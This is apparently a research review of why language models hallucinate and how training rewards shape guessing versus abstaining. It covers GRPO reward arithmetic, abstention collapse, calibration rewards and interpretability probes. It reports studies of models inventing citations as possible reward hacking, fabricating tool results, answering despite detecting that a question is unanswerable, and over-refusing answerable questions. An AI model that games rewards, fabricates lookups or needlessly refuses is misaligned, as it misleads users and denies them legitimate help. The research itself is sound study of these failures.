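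Guessing has other possible causes. Pre-training alone produces a tendency to complete a sentence with a plausible fact, and Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers the model does not know can strengthen it. Grading might then fail to remove this tendency without having caused it. This weaker claim is closer to what Kalai and colleagues say about the *Nature* experiment, which tests whether a score would favour a remedy and does not train any model.

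Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether models invent citations because they don't know real ones or because training rewards them for it. Reward hacking means earning a high score while doing worse at what the score is supposed to measure. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but little-cited ones, and a third had no source at all. A model that invents citations only because it cannot recall real ones should do so about equally often for the last two groups.

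The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pre-training) to 56.7% afterwards. Asking for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. However, the increase after post-training was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted models would be most likely to invent citations.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works exist. It gave the higher score to the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A careless grader would therefore reward invented sources. But post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may supply citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

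A stronger test would train copies of one model with different rewards and change nothing else. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, still lists the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis that needs such a test. It recommends measuring hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions. Even a clear result would show only that rewards can cause guessing. It would not show whether leaderboards caused guessing in commercial models, because that depends on how companies used the scores, which outsiders can rarely observe.

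### What abstaining costs

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that the remedy would work but drive users away. Xing says people want a confident answer to any question and companies have a commercial reason to provide one. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini lost about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided by abstaining, and the consistency check for Gemini 3 Pro removed one right answer for every two wrong ones. That check was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. Many users would accept GPT-5-mini's tradeoff, while someone looking for ideas might reject Gemini 3 Pro's. But GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, and a product that declined that often in ordinary use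 would frustrate people. The rate should be much lower in everyday conversations, because SimpleQA asks about unusually obscure facts.

Kalai and colleagues allow for models that differ in how cautious they are. An open rubric can set the penalty for wrong answers to zero and ask for a best guess. Yet they concede that users rarely specify a threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to real use. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess too often when a user just asks a question. The proposal does not settle how a model should behave by default.

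Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstentions is also crude. A user may find "probably in the autumn of 1910" more useful than an exact guess or a refusal, but that answer fits none of these categories well.

OpenAI replies that recognising a gap in knowledge can take much less computation than filling it. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. Recognising a gap is harder when the model has partial knowledge. The consistency check needed two answers and a comparison for every question. Using signals that the network already produces, such as the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found, might take less computation.

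*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that a language model cannot detect when its answer lacks support, so better grading would only teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. Models do learn abstention as a pattern, but Kang and colleagues' experiments showed that the pattern can depend on what the model knows. GPT-5-mini also answered correctly on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and about 9% of those it had first declined, which is hard to explain if it cannot detect gaps in its knowledge at all.

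### Errors that a penalty does not prevent

A penalty for wrong answers changes a model's decision only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong, and some errors come without one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the study that tested whether models could tell similar scientists apart, also includes 500 questions about everyday choices. Its motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On the 500 questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

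The models presumably know that washing a car requires the car. The study attributes the error to a strong association between short distances and walking. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 95%, that answer passes even the 90% threshold set by a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. The same applies to a model that learned during fine-tuning to place Milan in Greece with high confidence.

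Kalai and colleagues' theory of pre-training allows for such errors, which they attribute to poor models rather than missing facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a better method, spelling out the word and counting, and got the correct answer of one. A penalty for wrong answers would have lowered DeepSeek-V3's score and exposed the problem, but the model would have had to detect that it was bad at counting letters to avoid the penalty.

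## What does reinforcement learning teach a model to do when it does not know?

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model's weights, rather than to rank finished models as a benchmark does. Developers rely on it to train reasoning models, mostly with questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The reward is usually binary, like the grading in most benchmarks. A right answer gets 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0.

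### A reward for right answers only

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward *r*ᵢ receives an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the rewards in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

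Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If none of the eight is right, all rewards are 0 and the group doesn't change the model. "I don't know" therefore becomes less likely after some groups, and its advantage is never positive. Wrong answers get the same negative advantage, but like right answers, they attempt the question. Making right answers more likely can make attempts more likely in general, including on questions the model cannot answer.

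Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tried this reward on 19,200 closed-book questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Both of their models stopped abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B had declined only 6% of the test questions before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got more questions right. Qwen2.5 7B had declined 32.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% even though it also got more questions right. The same reward can therefore reduce or increase wrong answers, depending on how often the model abstained before training.

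### Raters who prefer confidence

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. Developers then often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, usually by fitting

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters who cannot check a fact choose a confident answer over "I'm not sure" 70% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the confident answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher, whether or not it is true. Reinforcement learning on that score then favours confident wording even when the language model has no basis for it. Raters who look up the facts could reverse the preference.

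Preference training does not always reduce abstention, though the argument above is plausible. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised abstention on questions that have no definite answer, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, lowered it. Tülu 3's preference labels came largely from another language model, GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of human raters.

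### Training on problems that always have an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the loss of abstention more directly. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. They then tested the models on word problems that lacked information needed to solve them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three declined at most 1% afterwards.

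The experiment shows that a model can lose its tendency to decline problems that nobody can answer because information is missing. It does not measure false answers about obscure facts, such as a birthday that the model never learned, because those questions do have answers.

AbstentionBench has the same limitation. It contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. For example, a question might give a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and ask how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. Both reasoning models (DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1) had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, although the figure is often cited against reinforcement learning. The stage-by-stage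 result for Tülu 3 is better evidence about reinforcement learning.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In such cases, the model has a usable warning sign but has not learned to act on it.

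OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports hallucination rates on PersonQA, a closed-book test about public figures. The rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The three models differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the increase in hallucinations.

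### Invented tools

A model can also make up information and present it as the result of a lookup. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that require a tool, such as giving the current time in Park Forest Village. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The paper counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

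Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems raised both hallucination rates, although the problems involved no tools. Yin and colleagues then trained the same model on tool-use tasks, once with written reasoning before each action and once without:

| Training | Reward on tool tasks | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
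| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. The two training runs used the same data and reward, but the run with reasoning also improved the model much more at the tasks, so that run may have changed the model more in every respect, including its readiness to act. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) interprets the maths result more simply, suggesting that the model learned to always produce an answer and did so even when none was possible.

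Telling the trained model not to use tools it lacked lowered the rate in the first test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Reasoning models that decline more often

Not all reasoning models guess more. GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini are both reasoning models, but only GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions. In AbstentionBench, o1 did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on some sets of questions with false premises, and increasing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

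Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain more often if some of the training questions are unanswerable. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their maths problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". On these, only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the word problems with missing information, instead of 8%. Its accuracy on ordinary school maths fell from 90% to 85%.

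The same model, trained only on maths, declined 99% of factual questions that have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were maths problems, so a model that had begun to decline most factual questions, answerable or not, would have scored just as well.

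Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, discourage needless refusals by deducting a point when the model declines an answerable question. Declining an unanswerable question earns 0.3 points, and correctly naming what is missing earns another 0.7. Their 3-billion-parameter model declined unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems. This reward requires each question to be labeled as answerable or unanswerable. For closed-book facts, the label would have to depend on which facts the particular model has learned, which changes during training.

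### Why the size of the reward may not matter

A developer could instead give a small, fixed reward for any abstention and let the model learn when to abstain. With GRPO, a small reward can have the same effect as a large one.

Take a group of eight with seven wrong answers and one abstention, and let the abstention earn *a* points more than a wrong answer. The mean is *a*/8 above the reward for a wrong answer, so the abstention lies 7*a*/8 above the mean. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is √7 *a*/8. The advantage of the abstention is therefore

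$$A = \frac{7a/8}{\sqrt{7}\,a/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

If wrong answers earn 0, the reward for abstaining, *a*, cancels out of the advantage calculation. A single abstention among seven wrong answers has an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns 0.1 or 1, the same as a single right answer would have in its place. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38.

The size of the reward for abstaining does matter if the group contains a right answer. In a group with one right answer worth 1 point, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is −0.11 if its reward is 0.1 and 1.73 if its reward is 1. A small reward therefore discourages abstention on questions that the model sometimes gets right, as intended, but only if at least one of the eight responses is right.

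On a question that the model never gets right, the developer wants the push towards abstaining. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so the push can carry over to questions it could answer. Right answers then become rarer in the samples. Suppose 30% of the answers a model gives are right. If it always answers, only 6% of groups of eight samples contain no right answer. If it abstains three times out of four, 44% of groups mix abstentions with only wrong answers, which favours abstaining, while just 11% mix abstentions with only right answers, which favours answering.

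Gao and colleagues trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When each training step used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. They found that early in training, the most common groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Once the model abstains every time, all rewards in a group are equal, so all advantages are zero and learning stops.

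### A way around the trap

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses each group of answers to estimate whether the model can answer the question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

This rule alone would still push the model towards abstaining early on, so training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the correct-only reward, under which groups without a right answer have no effect. In the second, all questions use the new rule. These are the results on Natural Questions, in per cent:

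| Reward | Llama: right | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: declined | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed (1, 0, −1) | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

KARL gave both models more right answers and fewer wrong ones than before training. Whether it is better than the fixed reward depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Compared with the fixed reward, KARL gave Llama 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, and it gave Qwen 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, KARL is better for Llama and the fixed reward is better for Qwen.

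The first stage has to preserve some abstention, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model still samples. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second.

### Collapse without normalised rewards

Training can produce a model that always abstains even without dividing by the standard deviation. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied training in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*. As with a graded test, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

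Let *s* be the probability that the model attempts a question, produced by applying the logistic function to an internal score *v*, and let *q* be its chance of being right if it does. The slope of the expected reward with respect to *v* is

$$s(1-s)\,\big[(1+L)\,q - L\big]$$

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 when the model attempts half of its questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. Developers often add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor. The reward and the penalty therefore have almost no effect on a model that has nearly stopped answering.

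The model can learn to decline every question even if it knows many of the answers. For example, suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which sets the threshold for answering at 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Attempting an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and attempting a hard one loses 3.4. If the model could adjust its behavior on each question separately, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the rest. If it has one shared tendency to answer, the larger loss on hard questions pushes it to decline the easy ones too. The average reward climbs from about −1.5 to 0 as this happens, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

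Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions and an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. They followed 500 questions that the model answered well. In all three runs, the median probability of attempting them fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. But when they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

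A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or decline, and the researchers built the training set so that answering every question would lose points. Collapse may be less likely with better-known facts or a smaller penalty.

Normalisation adds a further problem when a model seldom answers. A lone answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The average advantage is 2.65 × (2*q* − 1), which is positive whenever *q* exceeds 50%. A developer who sets the threshold at 82% would therefore train the model to attempt questions that it has only a 60% chance of answering correctly.

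### A reward sweep on two models

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining and kept the others at 1 and −1. They used GRPO with eight answers per question to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The results are in per cent:

| Reward for abstaining | Qwen-3-4B: right | Qwen-3-4B: wrong | Qwen-3-4B: declined | Granite-3.3-2B: right | Granite-3.3-2B: wrong | Granite-3.3-2B: declined |
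|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Before training, Qwen got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong when it had to answer every one. After training with a reward of 0.3, it got 10.3% wrong and declined 41%. Granite declined every question at the same reward.

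The models' starting accuracy may explain the difference. Qwen started with 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong, so answering every question earned it an average of 0.35 points, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. Granite started with 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong, so answering every question earned it −0.06. Always abstaining therefore earned Granite more than always answering at abstention rewards of 0 and 0.3, where the model collapsed or nearly did, but not at −0.25. This matches the condition in Che and colleagues' theory, although two models are a small test of it.

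Part of Qwen's improvement came from having the option to decline, which it did not have for the 32.5% figure. With that option and no training, it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. Training at a reward of 0.3 then lowered both figures by 17 points. Declining at random would have removed more than two right answers for every wrong one, so the model learned something about which questions to avoid. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

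Before reinforcement learning, Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended maths problems, and training it with a reward of −0.25 for that answer left the abstention rate at zero. Jha and colleagues could raise the rate on these problems only by first fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention.

### Rewards that adapt to the question

A reward can also depend on how hard each question is for the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents, which look for evidence before they answer. When they trained a model from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions, which is consistent with the √7 calculation.

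Their adaptive method first estimates the model's chance *p* of answering each question correctly and sets the basic reward for abstaining to

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 if the chance is 50% and 0.45 if it is 5%. The method then lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

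In agents that had first learned to search from examples, training without a reward for abstaining gave 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong answers. The adaptive reward gave 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave a similar share of wrong answers (27.3%) but only 48.8% right, about 4 points fewer than the adaptive reward. The developer still has to choose *γ* for the adaptive reward. Also, an agent's failed search is a more visible warning than a gap in a model's memory.

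### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence *c* from the usual reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

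$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². The model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an unknown birthday, a guess with 100% confidence gets an average reward of −0.99, while the same guess with a confidence of 1 in 365 gets almost zero.

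The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, an honest model would earn −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.21 at *p* = 0.3 and 0 at *p* = 0, so it could improve its score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on these questions and on six other datasets, including closed-book trivia.

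| Training | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on the other tasks but improved it on the training task, probably because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when more of its answers are right. The confidence reward produced far better calibration on both, with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers achieved most of the same benefit on the training task, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it required a second large model. On the other tasks, the classifier's error was 0.24, slightly worse than with the confidence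 reward.

Che and colleagues argue that this design avoids the collapse into abstention because the model cannot decline to answer during training. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and shows "I don't know" when the model's confidence falls below it. In a test of a similar reward on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's hidden state, so the test does not show that the model would state its confidence accurately in words.

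Damani and colleagues' method reduces hallucinations only if the product uses the model's confidence score. The model still gives a false answer when it does not know, and a user who sees that answer without the score is no better off.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, reports how often models guess. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Ravikumar notes that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model gave a wrong answer to, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly:

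$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{right answers}}$$

Artificial Analysis reported the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the rates for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026):

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
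| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they cannot give the right answer, so strong general ability evidently does not determine whether a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than half the time in such cases, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always declines to answer.

The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers overall. A model that gets 80% of questions right and has a rate of 50% gives false answers to 10% of all questions, while one that gets 20% right and has a rate of 20% gives false answers to 16%. Declining a question also lowers the rate, even if the model could have answered it correctly.

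These figures do not show that reinforcement learning caused the differences, because the models also differ in what they learned in pre-training, in their fine-tuning examples (which can teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions) and in their effort settings. A model that knows more also has a different set of questions it cannot answer, and it may be harder for the model to recognise that it does not know the answers. Gao and colleagues and Jha and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training the same model in different ways, but only in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

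## Can the network's internals show which cause produced an error?

Training copies of one model with different rewards can show what makes it guess. Often, though, a developer has only one finished model and one false answer, and wants to find the cause by examining the network. The circuits for fact recall may not explain errors from fine-tuning, earlier mistakes, sampling or rewards, but other mechanisms in the network might, because it does more than retrieve facts. For example, the features that make a chat model decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names store no facts.

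Random sampling is a partial exception. Software outside the network randomly picks the token, so the network's internals can show only how probable the false token was.

### Right answers that a model never gives

A false answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters express with what their hidden states encode. They used about 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. They then scored every candidate answer and calculated

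$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

To measure what a model expresses, they scored each answer by the probability that the model would write it, or would call it true when asked. To measure what a model encodes, they trained a linear probe to judge answers from the model's hidden states, using a separate set of questions for training. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

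When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe had not seen the test facts, so it must have relied on information in the model's hidden states. Some of that information may be general, such as which names sound like record labels. The probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it writes an answer. Still, the result means that some facts labeled "Unknown" in the fine-tuning experiments, based on 170 sampled answers per question, may already have been in the weights.

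*On the Tip of the Tongue* examines the last step of the computation, where the right token loses to a rival. If *h* is the final hidden state and *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the output vectors of the right token and its strongest rival, the right token's lead is

$$M = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

The model picks the rival when *M* is negative. In a substantial share of such failures, the researchers could still decode the right token from earlier layers. They then raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this put the right token first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The edit doesn't show why *M* was negative. Either fine-tuning on similar names or a misleading sentence earlier in the text could have made it so.

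### Missing facts and failures of access

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied how many errors come from facts that a model has stored but cannot recall. Their paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the responses to either task were right. It counted as known only if the model passed four separate questions without the article's text, which in the Oasis example were two asking for the club and two asking for the band.

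Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11–12%. Smaller models were missing many more facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85% of them, while the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%.

Models failed on rare facts mainly because they could not recall what they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited ones. Most models were also worse at naming the band from the club than the club from the band. This gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

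The definitions make failures of access look more common than they would in ordinary use. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 92% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 72% of the time. Calderon and colleagues also drew their facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data. A model is more likely to lack the birthplace of someone who appears on a single obscure web page. The study still shows that missing knowledge is not the main reason the strongest models fail on encyclopedic facts.

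### Reasoning that reaches stored facts

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question involves no calculation or intermediate steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with three models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. They sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 closed-book questions. With reasoning on, the chance of at least one right answer rose in every model and nearly doubled in one.

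Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Very long filler reduced the benefit.

The content of the reasoning helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra. The researchers extracted lists of facts like this one, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the lists to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The model therefore had the answer in its weights but needed related facts in its context to retrieve it.

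Final answers were wrong more often when the reasoning contained a false fact. On one set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both kinds of error, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They plotted the success rate with a false fact against the rate without one, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, instead of the 1 expected if false facts made no difference. This suggests a smaller effect than the overall figures do. Some of that effect may be an artefact, because random error in the rates on the horizontal axis also flattens a fitted line.

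*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, recall the facts stored in their parameters as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this recall. Training can therefore affect whether a model retrieves a fact it has stored, as well as whether it stores the fact at all.

### Confident errors about known facts

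A model can also give a false answer with high confidence to a question it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes and advice that guessing is better than not answering.

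The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first token and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above this threshold for between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 50% in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 90% in the instruction-tuned version.

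Confident errors recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on one dataset, they overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for equally sized random samples of errors.

The follow-up paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test whether the models had stored the facts. Steering changes a model's hidden states in a way that tends to make its answers more accurate. It might bring out a fact that is in the weights, but it cannot supply one that the model never learned. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts that the model had seemed to know and less than 8% of the other errors. This supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

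### Neurons that predict false answers

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a network that are active when it makes something up. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward layer, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They measured the contribution of neuron *j* at token *t* as

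$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where *h*ₜ is the layer's output and *h*ₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that comes from that neuron. A classifier then learned to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. The training method favoured classifiers that use very few neurons. The researchers called the neurons whose activity pointed to a false answer "H-neurons".

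A classifier could detect hallucinations using at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons, called H-neurons. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, it was right on 81.0% of trivia answers, compared with 61.1% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. It also did better on biomedical questions (69.5% against 52.8%). It was less reliable on questions about things that do not exist. Its accuracy on these was 96.7% in Llama 3.3 70B, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

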